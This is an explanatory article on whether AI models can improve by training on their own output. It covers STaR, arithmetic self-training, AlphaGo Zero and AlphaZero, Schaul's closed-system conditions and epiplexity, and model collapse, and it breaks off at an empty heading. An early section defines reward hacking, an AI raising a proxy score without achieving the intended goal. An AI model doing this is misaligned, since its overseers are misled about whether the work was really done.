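# Can AI systems keep improving on data they generate themselves?

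## What self-training is and where people enter it

Self-training means training an AI model on data that it, or an earlier version of it, generated. The data may be games that a program played against copies of itself, solutions to mathematics problems, computer code or ordinary prose. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why developers use self-training. Expert-written data is expensive and scarce, and once a model is about as good as the people correcting it, it may no longer learn much from their corrections. Researchers disagree about how much a model can improve this way.

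### Models, training and reward

A generative model is a program that produces new examples of some kind of data, such as text or images. A language model does this for text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After the phrase "so long and thanks for", for example, a model might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To generate text, a computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, a process called sampling. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, and self-training makes use of that variation.

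Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and each wrong prediction shifts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Both procedures make the training text more probable, including any mistakes in it, such as a wrong sum.

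Reinforcement learning adds a score, called the reward, to each output the model produces, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward can come from people who compare answers or from a judge, which is a model that scores outputs. It can also come from a verifier, a check whose result does not depend on a model's judgment, such as applying the rules of Go or running a program. An intrinsic reward is instead computed from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers.

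Most rewards are proxies, which stand in for what the designers want. For example, designers may want sound reasoning when their program can only compare final answers. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted it to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which uses the term policy for a model's way of choosing outputs. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A scores strictly higher than B on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. This condition is weak because it requires only that such a pair exist, not that training will arrive at A.

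### The loop

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early self-training loop using GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote out solutions to addition problems, among other tasks. One round on the addition problems goes as follows.

1. Get a task. A program draws 10,000 problems from a pool of 50,000 random sums.
2. Generate answers. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes its working column by column and ends with an answer.
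3. Score and filter. A program compares the answer with the correct sum and discards the solution if they differ.
4. Train. The researchers fine-tune the model on the solutions that remain.
5. Repeat, with the newly trained model generating the next batch.

For problems that GPT-J missed, Zelikman and colleagues also gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write working that led to that answer. At the start, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%. It never saw a human-written solution beyond the handful of examples, but its training did use the correct answer to every problem, through the filter and the hints.

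Keeping the correct solutions and fine-tuning on them is a rough form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong answers add nothing to training, so without the hints, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. Sampling with more randomness does not obviously help. When Zelikman and colleagues tried it, more solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and training on those produced worse models.

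A loop can also run without an answer key. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model from scratch on 2 million correct sums of up to ten digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 new problems, one digit longer than the last batch, then trained on its answers and the earlier data. Without a filter, accuracy fell within a few rounds because errors in one batch produced more errors in the next. The researchers had noticed that wrong answers tended to be too short, so they discarded any answer that fell too far below the longest in its batch. With that one change, the model stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits across 60 rounds.

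For multiplication, they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four models agreed on it. On problems multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, while the answers they kept were right 93.3% of the time. Neither filter requires a known correct answer. Both work because, in arithmetic, longer sums have longer answers and independently trained models seldom make the same mistake.

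### Where people enter

There are seven points at which people may enter such a loop. The two addition experiments fill them in differently.

| Point of entry | Zelikman and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting corpus | GPT-J's pretraining text, plus a few worked examples | 2 million sums with correct answers |
| Tasks | Random sums of one to five digits | Random sums, one digit longer each round |
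| Rules | Ordinary addition, in a fixed layout for the working | Ordinary addition |
| Scoring | A program compares the answer with the true sum | A program compares the answer's length with others in the batch |
| Filter | Keep correct solutions | Drop answers below a length threshold that the researchers chose |
| Decision to stop | When accuracy stops rising | After 60 rounds |
| Final evaluation | Share of correct sums at each length | Share of answers that match the true sum exactly |

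No person graded a solution in either experiment, but people shaped every row. In other projects, people do the scoring or filtering themselves. Chatbot developers commonly pay people to say which of two answers is better. For the WANLI dataset, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model proposed difficult examples for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and human annotators filtered and relabelled them.

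So the phrase "without human feedback" needs careful reading. It usually means that no person scores the outputs, which settles one row of the table and leaves the other six open. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, sort methods on a ladder of five levels:

- At the bottom, people supply an answer or a judgement for each training example.
- One level up, a reward model or judge applies human criteria to many outputs.
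- At the middle level the reward comes from somewhere else, such as the model's confidence, a stored reference answer or the result of running a program.
- At the fourth level the system also generates or selects its own tasks.
- The top level is an idealised loop in which tasks, rewards and model develop together, and people keep only the overall intent, the safety constraints and independent oversight.

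They call some of these regimes "human-free" for brevity, but add that the label does not mean people have no influence. For example, an expert may have written the reference answer that a program checks against. They also point out that providing a separate answer for every task is still close to human supervision of each example, while one fixed set of rules can score any number of new attempts. This is a large part of why games suit self-training so well.

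Definitions of self-improvement are similarly permissive. Yang, Xerri and colleagues' definition rules out ongoing human annotation but allows verifiers, reward models and even teacher models. A teacher brings in knowledge the student did not have, so a system with a teacher can meet their definition without being a strictly closed loop, in which nothing new enters from outside after the start. Lee and colleagues' addition experiment comes close to a strictly closed loop, since the only outside inputs after the first round are new random numbers and a schedule that makes them longer.

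Published work mostly stays well short of full autonomy. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classified nearly all of them as having an automatic improvement signal, with people auditing the results and deciding what to deploy. They sorted this sample largely by keyword rules and could not cover unpublished company work. The overall pattern is probably right for the open literature but may not hold inside the leading laboratories.

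### Improvement, plateau and degradation

When a model is measured after every round, continued improvement means its results keep rising, a plateau means further rounds no longer change them, and degradation means they fall. Which of these happens can depend on the measure, because a model may gain on one while losing on another.

The most common measure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on problems kept out of the training data. It overstates ability if test questions have leaked into training, which happens easily when both come from the web. It can also hide a gain if the test leaves little room for improvement. For example, *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports that two generations of a 27-billion-parameter model, trained on records of its own work with software tools, did no better than the original on one measurement, but that measurement used an exam the model already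 passed nine times in ten.

Accuracy on a single try also misses skills that appear only occasionally. For that there is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, a single attempt almost always fails, but with k = 64 the formula gives about a 0.96 chance of at least one success. A skill that the model rarely shows may therefore still be present, and a filter can select the rare successes for training. The same arithmetic supports a more modest reading of some results. If training raises first-attempt accuracy but leaves pass@64 unchanged, the model may only be producing more often what it could already produce. This is called sharpening, which means shifting probability towards answers the model already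 tended to give.

The formula applies to a single problem, not to the average success rate across a test. If a model always solves 5% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 0.05 and its pass@64 is also 0.05. Guessing inflates pass@k, since 64 random guesses at a question with five options will almost certainly include the right one. In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that using the observed success rate in its place gives results that are too low on average. The standard remedy is to sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one success. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 5 successes in 100 attempts and k = 10, this gives 0.416, against 0.401 from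 the simple formula. The attempts must also be separate draws from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that treat the test cases run on a single program as independent attempts.

Open-ended text has no answer key, so researchers often use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Lower is better. If a model assigns probability P to a text of n tokens, its perplexity is P^(−1/n), so a model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so it is best for comparing models that divide text the same way. In self-training, the test text must also come from outside the loop. A model usually predicts its own output well, so low perplexity on that output is not evidence of quality.

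Diversity needs its own measure, because a model can stay accurate while its outputs become more alike. One can count distinct solutions, or compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues stress that a concentrated distribution is not necessarily correct. Concentration is a problem when a model always writes the same story, but not when it always gives the one right answer to a sum.

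### Three positions

One view is that a closed loop of self-training can keep improving a system without a fixed limit. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A second view is that models trained on their own output lose quality or variety from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse. A third is that the outcome depends on whether the domain has rules that a machine can check, as games and mathematics do but much of culture does not. Chen and colleagues partly support this view, writing that self-training works where answers are checkable and degrades elsewhere.

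## The case that a system can keep improving on its own data

On this view, the data a system starts with does not limit how good it can become. If the system can find and recognise better answers than the ones it usually gives, it can train on them, then use its improved abilities to search again. The best evidence comes from two board-game programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained without any human games and presented in 2017.

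### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described the first of them, AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating expert players, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and random parameters, so its first moves were random.

The program combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the rules of the game to try out sequences of moves from that position.

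1. Explore. From the current position, the search follows a line of play, choosing at each step the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average estimate of the positions it has already reached through that move. The other is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried.
2. Evaluate. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning there, and the search updates the averages for every move along the line.
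3. Move. After 1,600 of these simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program plays a move that the search visited often.
4. Score. When the game ends, a program applies the scoring rules and records the winner.
5. Train. The network's move probabilities shift towards the search's choices, and its estimates of the winner shift towards the actual results.
6. Repeat, with the new network guiding the search.

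The training step minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the probability that the search gave it and p is the probability that the network gave it. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search.

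The network improves because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 0.6 and a defensive move 0.05. The search tries the capture first, but the positions that follow turn out badly, so the capture's average value falls and more simulations go to other moves. By the end, the defensive move may have most of the visits. Training then raises the probability the network gives that move. In similar positions, the search now tries the defensive move early and uses its simulations to examine what follows.

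However, the search depends on the network's own estimates, so the two could in principle reinforce each other's mistakes. Game results help correct these mistakes because the rules determine the winner regardless of the network's estimates. Results are relatively easy to predict from positions near the end of a game, when only a few moves remain. Once the estimates for those positions are reliable, the search can use them to evaluate earlier ones.

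A round of training may not improve the network, so DeepMind required each new network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one before it could generate training data. This tested the new network's quality without a person having to judge its play.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. That version beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89 games to 11.

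AlphaGo Zero's match with AlphaGo Master is informative because the two programs used the same learning algorithm and type of network. Master lost despite the apparent advantage of starting from human games, along with some hand-designed features, which shows that the human games were unnecessary. It is less clear whether they did any harm, since the programs differed in other ways.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human experts. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. A model can therefore improve at a task even as it matches human data less closely, which makes similarity to humans an unreliable measure of self-training.

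The ratings of the 40-day version suggest that its network could still have learned much more from the search. DeepMind used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network scored 3,055 when it simply played the move it rated highest, and 5,185 with the search. So after 29 million games, the search was still finding far better moves than the network did alone. More training might not have closed the gap, though, because a network of fixed size may be unable to absorb everything a search finds.

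### AlphaZero and the limits of the example

Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to three games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, calling the system AlphaZero. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. The researchers trained a separate network for each game from a random start, and each network then played a 100-game match against a leading program.

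| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times were short because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated games at once. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and kept updating one network, so the loop did not depend on that safeguard.

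Stockfish examined about 70 million chess positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000. AlphaZero won with far less search because its network directed the search to better moves. The match conditions may have held Stockfish back somewhat, since it had a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. But Scientific American reported that AlphaZero also won a longer match of 1,000 games, with 155 wins, 6 losses and the rest drawn.

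These programs come very close to a strictly closed loop. People supplied the rules, the network design and settings such as the amount of random exploration, and nothing entered from outside after that.

Self-taught chess and Go programs show that a system can improve beyond human play, but not that it can improve without limit. Both games are finite, so a best possible way to play exists, and a program that reached it could not improve further. The claim about human play also needs some qualification, because researchers later found odd strategies that beat otherwise superhuman self-taught Go programs.

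The rules also let the search calculate exactly what position follows from any move, and they determine who has won. Both are hard to replace in other fields. A program being trained to give medical advice or write novels has no rules that specify exactly what follows from its choices or whether it has succeeded.

### Schaul's conditions for a closed system

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), by Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, is probably the clearest statement of the optimistic view. It is a position paper, with no experiments, on what a closed loop would need to work outside games, especially in language.

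Schaul imagines a closed system, with no inputs or outputs. An agent inside the system learns, and an observer outside measures the agent's performance but cannot send those measurements back in. The agent therefore has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a judge, which the designers must get right before they start. The process counts as self-improvement if the agent's own outputs shape what it learns from and its performance, as measured by the observer, keeps rising.

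He argues that an agent in such a system can master any capability if three conditions hold:

- Feedback. The internal reward must be informative enough to learn from, and must keep agreeing with what the observer wants as the agent changes.
- Coverage. The agent must keep producing data across everything the observer cares about. A reward that ranks answers perfectly is no help if the agent never comes up with the good answer.
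- Scale. The system needs enough computing power and memory.

AlphaGo Zero meets all three conditions. It was trained to win under the rules, which is almost exactly what people who watch Go care about. Random exploration kept its games varied, and DeepMind paid for the processors it needed.

It is easy to accept that each condition is necessary, but the claim that they are together sufficient is more ambitious. It rests mainly on the track record of reinforcement learning, where fairly simple methods have solved hard problems once researchers gave them enough computation. Many of those successes are in games, so they are weaker evidence for areas where the reward itself is in doubt. Schaul acknowledges that reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour in light of its reward but cannot correct the reward.

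His main example is a system for mathematics. The observer cares only whether the system has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The system contains an agent, a collection of theorems and conjectures, an initially empty collection of lemmas, and a proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each new verified proof of a statement in the first collection. It may also invent lemmas and store them for later use. Over time it could learn to break hard theorems into easier parts, build up a library of reusable results, and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis.

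No step in this story seems impossible, but mathematics is a favourable case because, as Schaul notes in a footnote, a proof checker avoids most of the feedback problem. Coverage remains hard even here. The checker can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is interesting, so an agent could fill its library with true but useless statements.

For language in general, Schaul wrote in 2024 that no existing way of training language models had good enough feedback. He went through three:

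- Predicting the next token gives a well-defined score, but the score is only loosely related to what people use the model for, and it offers no guidance beyond the existing text.
- Human preferences match what people want by definition, but collecting them means opening the system.
- A reward model trained on past preferences can run inside a closed system, but it is open to reward hacking and becomes unreliable on outputs unlike those it has seen.

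Schaul therefore argued that a closed system could keep improving in open-ended language if someone found a robust judge that stayed in line with the observer's aims, but did not claim to have one.

He did propose a way around the problem, using many narrow games in place of one universal judge. He takes the term "language game" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and uses it to mean a set of rules, which a programmer could write as code, for how one or more players exchange text and how to score each player at the end. Debates and negotiations can take this form. Scoring a particular negotiation is manageable, even though nobody knows how to score good thinking in general. The agent would play many different games, and a higher-level process would choose which ones.

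This makes the judge's job easier, because the higher-level process only has to determine, after a game has been played, whether it did the agent more good than harm. But someone or something still has to decide what counts as good. Schaul acknowledges that the higher-level process has no well-defined feedback once the agent also invents its own games. He leaves open whether a stand-in such as learning progress (how much the agent is still learning from a game) would be enough.

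### Can computation add information?

A more basic objection is that a closed system receives nothing from outside, so it has no obvious source of new knowledge even if its feedback is perfect.

Information theory has a theorem that seems to settle the matter, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some feature of the world, X the data that people have collected about it, and Y anything a computer produces from X. Then

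I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a program can sharpen a blurred photograph or describe it in words, but the result cannot contain more information about the original scene than the photograph did. Synthetic data is in the same position. If a model learned from X and then wrote Y, a second model that trains on Y can't get more information about W than X already held.

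The theorem is correct. The usual reply is that mutual information doesn't measure what a real learner gains, because it doesn't include the effort needed to extract the information.

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and together they determine the best move in every position. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules alone, and would learn nothing from a library of perfect games. Everyone else would learn a great deal from the library, because it contains the results of a computation they could never carry out.

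The essayist Gwern makes this reply informally in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025). A language model trained on games played by Stockfish can learn to play decent fast chess without any search. The games contain no information that the rules don't, so the model must be learning the results of Stockfish's computation. Gwern extends the point to ordinary language models. If a model writes many answers to a question, selects the best and trains on it, the new model can do nearly as well in one attempt as the old one did in many. AlphaGo Zero's training does essentially the same thing with the results of its search.

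The extension depends on the word "best". In chess, more search leads to better moves, and unlimited computing power would allow perfect play. Gwern concedes that language models have no comparable way to improve without bound.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the argument in mathematical form. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program P that minimises

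|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to record the data, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract, and the second is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

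With these definitions, computation can create information. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns k random bits into a longer string of n bits that no fast algorithm can tell apart from truly random ones. Such generators very probably exist, but nobody has proved it. The output contains only k bits of information by the ordinary measure, but Finzi and colleagues prove that it contains nearly n for a learner with limited time.

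But almost all of that new information is noise, with epiplexity close to zero. A system in a closed loop could generate such data forever and learn nothing from it. So the question is which computations produce structure.

They tested this with cellular automata. Each was a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updated every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the outcome. They compared three rules.

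- Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns. The models learned it almost at once, and there was little to learn.
- Rule 30 produces apparent chaos, and the models made no progress.
- Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. The models improved slowly and steadily, and took in much more structure than with the other two.

The three programs are almost identical and use the same amount of computation, but only one of them generated data worth prolonged study.

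This answers the objection from information theory, but it doesn't show that self-training will work in a particular case. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner absorbs, but that structure may be useless for anything else. The general theorem that highly structured data exists is also weak. It guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's size, a rate Finzi and colleagues call very modest.

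The inequality still applies fully to facts that don't follow from the information a system already has. However long a system studied the rules of chess, it could not learn from them who won the 1972 world championship.

### Pretraining on programs that a model writes

If computation alone can produce useful structure, a model might learn something about real-world data without seeing any of it. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, Stanford and elsewhere tested this in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026).

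The researchers used two small networks of the same design, both starting from random parameters. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs, which a computer runs to produce sequences of bytes. The other, the learner, then trains to predict each sequence one byte at a time. The programs are in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation, and the researchers designed it so that every string of symbols runs without an error.

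The difficulty is choosing a reward for the generator. Cowsik and colleagues calculate how training on a sequence would change the learner's parameters, and give the highest rewards to sequences that would move them further in the direction they have moved over roughly the second half of training so far. Sequences the learner has mastered get less reward because they would hardly change the parameters, and noise gets less because it would push them in unrelated directions. Rewarding sequences just for being hard to predict would fail, since random bytes are the hardest of all and contain nothing to learn. The reward is a measure of learning progress, the kind of proxy that Schaul had left as an open question.

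The reward steered the generator towards structure. Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that output Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, in arithmetic that wraps around at 256. None of 164 million programs drawn at random produced any of these four kinds of sequence.

They then tested the learner on real data that it had never trained on, including web text, images, speech, melodies, human DNA and source code. Its predictions improved steadily with computation. The loss followed the curve

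L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that the loss approaches, and α sets how fast it gets there. For text, α was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in earlier studies that trained on real text. For C source code it was 0.116, against 0.17.

The method is not competitive with ordinary training, despite those exponents. They describe how fast the loss approaches its floor, and the floor here can be much higher. In one comparison, a learner with 1 million parameters scored 5.34 bits per byte on web text. The generator clearly helped, since random guessing scores 8 bits and training on random programs lowered the loss only to 7.75. But a score of 5.34 is like choosing among about 40 equally likely characters each time, which is worse than predicting from a simple table of how often each character occurs in English.

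Although the model had never seen a word, it had learned skills that apply to many kinds of sequence, such as detecting repetition and continuing a pattern. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar task, such as reversing a string or looking up an item in a list, it inferred the rule and reached almost 100% accuracy.

Hand-designed data remained competitive with self-play data. Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on sentences from random artificial grammars, which people had designed to have the nested structure of language. These models did better than the self-play models on text and code, but worse on images, music and sound. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), a computer searches for programs whose output makes good pretraining data. It scores them against a real target dataset, so the system still depends on outside data. Programs it found using block-stacking and box-pushing puzzles helped with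 language about as much as programs it found using language itself. This supports the idea that very different kinds of data share some structure. But a program found using one text collection did no better overall on other datasets than a program that a person had written.

Cowsik and colleagues never trained their learner on real data, but they used some to decide how it would train. They chose settings such as the learning rate by checking results on web text and DNA, and chose the reward after trying several at small scale.

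The most practical result is that self-play shortened later training on real data. The researchers tested this with their largest learner, which had 24.4 million parameters. On a collection of environmental sounds, it needed 320 million tokens to finish training, while a network starting from random weights needed 496 million. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in final quality was much smaller, and the comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play, which would have to be spread over many later uses. Nobody knows yet whether the benefit holds in models thousands of times larger.

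Cowsik and colleagues distinguish structure that many kinds of data share from "contingent information", the facts about a particular world. Self-play can generate more and more of the shared structure, but the facts must come from contact with the world. In their formula, the missing facts raise the lowest loss the model can reach. They therefore expect their method to plateau on real data, at a level well short of a model trained on text about the world.

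### Learning from an environment

An agent can learn about the world without human text by acting and observing what happens. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that this will become the main source of progress in AI. They expect that the strongest systems will soon have little left to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. Agents would instead learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based largely on measurements of the world.

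People often cite this essay alongside AlphaZero as if both made the same case. Cowsik and colleagues cite it for the idea that computing power alone could sustain improvement. But an agent that runs chemistry experiments is not in a closed loop. It chooses the experiments, so in one sense it generates its own data, but the results come from the chemicals. The agent can learn things from each result that it could not have worked out by thinking, and the data-processing inequality does not limit what it can learn this way.

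AlphaZero also learned by acting in an environment, but its environment was a game, which a computer can simulate exactly because the rules describe it completely. A simulated laboratory or economy contains only what its designers put in, and an agent that trains there long enough may learn the simulation's mistakes. Real experiments avoid this problem, but they are slow and expensive, and an agent could not run 44 million of them in nine hours, as AlphaZero did with games.

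Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build systems that learn by reinforcement from their own experience instead of from human data. That experience could come from simulations or from the real world. Simulations would have to be rich enough to be worth mastering, and success in the real world would provide little evidence about closed loops.

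## The case that models degrade when trained on their own output

The second view of self-training is that it makes models worse when nothing keeps them from just copying their own output. Each new model then learns to reproduce whatever the last one generated, including its mistakes and omissions. AlphaGo Zero also trained on its own games, but its search and the rules of Go kept it from simply learning to repeat its own moves.

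Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when researchers worried that AI-generated text and images would fill the web and end up in the training data of later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known. The term covers a loss of variety and a loss of quality, which do not always happen together.

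### How variety disappears

A normal distribution (a bell curve) is a very simple generative model with only two parameters, its mean and its variance. Training it means estimating both from n data points, and generating data means drawing n new points from the fitted curve. Each later model trains only on the points generated by the model before it.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. It tends to come out slightly low, because the mean of a sample sits closer to the sample's points than the true mean does. On average, the estimate is 1 − 1/n times the true variance, so after t generations

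expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance.

With n = 100, each generation loses only 1% on average, but after 100 generations about 37% of the variance is left.

The standard correction is to divide by n − 1 instead of n when averaging. This keeps the expected variance constant, but individual runs still collapse. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. In a few runs the variance grows very large, which keeps the average up while the variance in the other runs shrinks. In a typical run with n = 100, about 36% of the variance remains after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13% without it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with the correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

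The model loses variety as the curve narrows, and it also loses accuracy because the mean drifts. Each refit moves the mean a small random distance, and nothing pulls it back. These steps shrink with the variance, so the mean eventually settles, usually in the wrong place. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, it ends up roughly one original standard deviation from where it started.

Suppose a language model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and generates 1,000 words. The chance that this word never appears is (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 0.37. If the next model estimates probabilities by counting the words in that output, it gives the missing word a probability of zero, and the word can never come back. A word that survives the first round can still disappear later, and the chance that any word starting at 0.001 is gone after ten rounds is about 84%. Eventually only one word is left, and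 each word's chance of being that word equals its share of the original text.

This is the same process as genetic drift, in which a small population loses gene variants by chance. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the parallel with the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift. It also notes that the parallel is looser for images, since no combination of pixels ever becomes strictly impossible. The parallel is also looser for neural language models, which give every token at least a tiny probability, so a rare word becomes extremely unlikely but can still appear.

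Chance losses of this kind can happen very slowly. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that a word that occurs λ times in the original data survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations, while one that occurs ten times will probably be lost. For the normal distribution, the number of generations before collapse grows in proportion to the sample size n. Because real training sets are enormous, Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could take a very long time if each model fits its data almost perfectly.

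### Three sources of error

Real models do not fit their data perfectly, and in experiments they have degraded within a handful of generations. Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error:

- Finite samples. This is the only error in the two examples above, and it disappears as the sample grows.
- Limits of the model class. Some models can't represent the data however much of it they get. A single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters, for example, puts much of its probability in the empty space between them.
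- Imperfect training. The training procedure may not find the best model in the class, for instance because it favours some solutions over others.

These errors can worsen one another. A model that wrongly gives some probability to the space between two clusters will generate points there, and the next model will learn from those points as if they were real data. A more flexible model may represent the original data better, but it can also fit the noise in a small sample more closely.

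Shumailov and colleagues also distinguish early collapse, when rare cases begin to disappear, from late collapse, when the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has very little variety. Early collapse is easy to miss because a model can lose rare cases while its average performance looks stable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) suggests watching for falling entropy, fewer distinct phrases and worse results on rare subjects. Shumailov and colleagues add that rare cases often concern marginalised groups, so losing them can make a model less fair.

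### The language-model experiment

To test this on text, Shumailov and colleagues first fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34.

They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset the same size as the original, which they used to train the next model. They repeated this for nine generations, with five runs in each of two settings, and tested every model on real Wikipedia text.

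| Original data kept | Passes over the data | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Rose by 20 to 28 points, to between the mid-50s and about 60 |
| A random 10% in each generation | 10 | Rose slightly, staying at or below about 42 |

The models got clearly worse when no real data remained, and only a little worse when 10% of it did. The models in the 10% setting also trained for twice as many passes, so the difference may not be due entirely to the real data. Even the worst models were far better at predicting Wikipedia text than OPT-125m had been before any fine-tuning. Shumailov and colleagues say that the later models learned some of the task.

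"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" gives an example that starts from a passage about who designed medieval English church towers. The first model continues it with a muddled but relevant paragraph about Perpendicular Revival architecture that dates an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next model, trained on the first one's output, places a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation the text is a long list of languages, and by the ninth it is a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

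This is a single example, but it fits what the researchers found when they used the first model to score text from later ones. More and more of that text was highly predictable, which is a loss of variety. A growing share also contained new errors that the first model would almost never have made, introduced by repeated training on model output.

Repetition such as the jackrabbit list is a common fault in generated text, so the researchers tested whether it was causing the decline. When they penalised the models for repeating themselves, the results got worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

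The way the researchers generated text probably affected the results. They used beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step, instead of drawing tokens at random. This favours common phrasing, so rare wording would have become rarer even with unlimited samples. However, every generation continued passages from real articles, which may have kept the models closer to the subject than if they had also written their own prompts.

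### Images, and the cost of preferring quality

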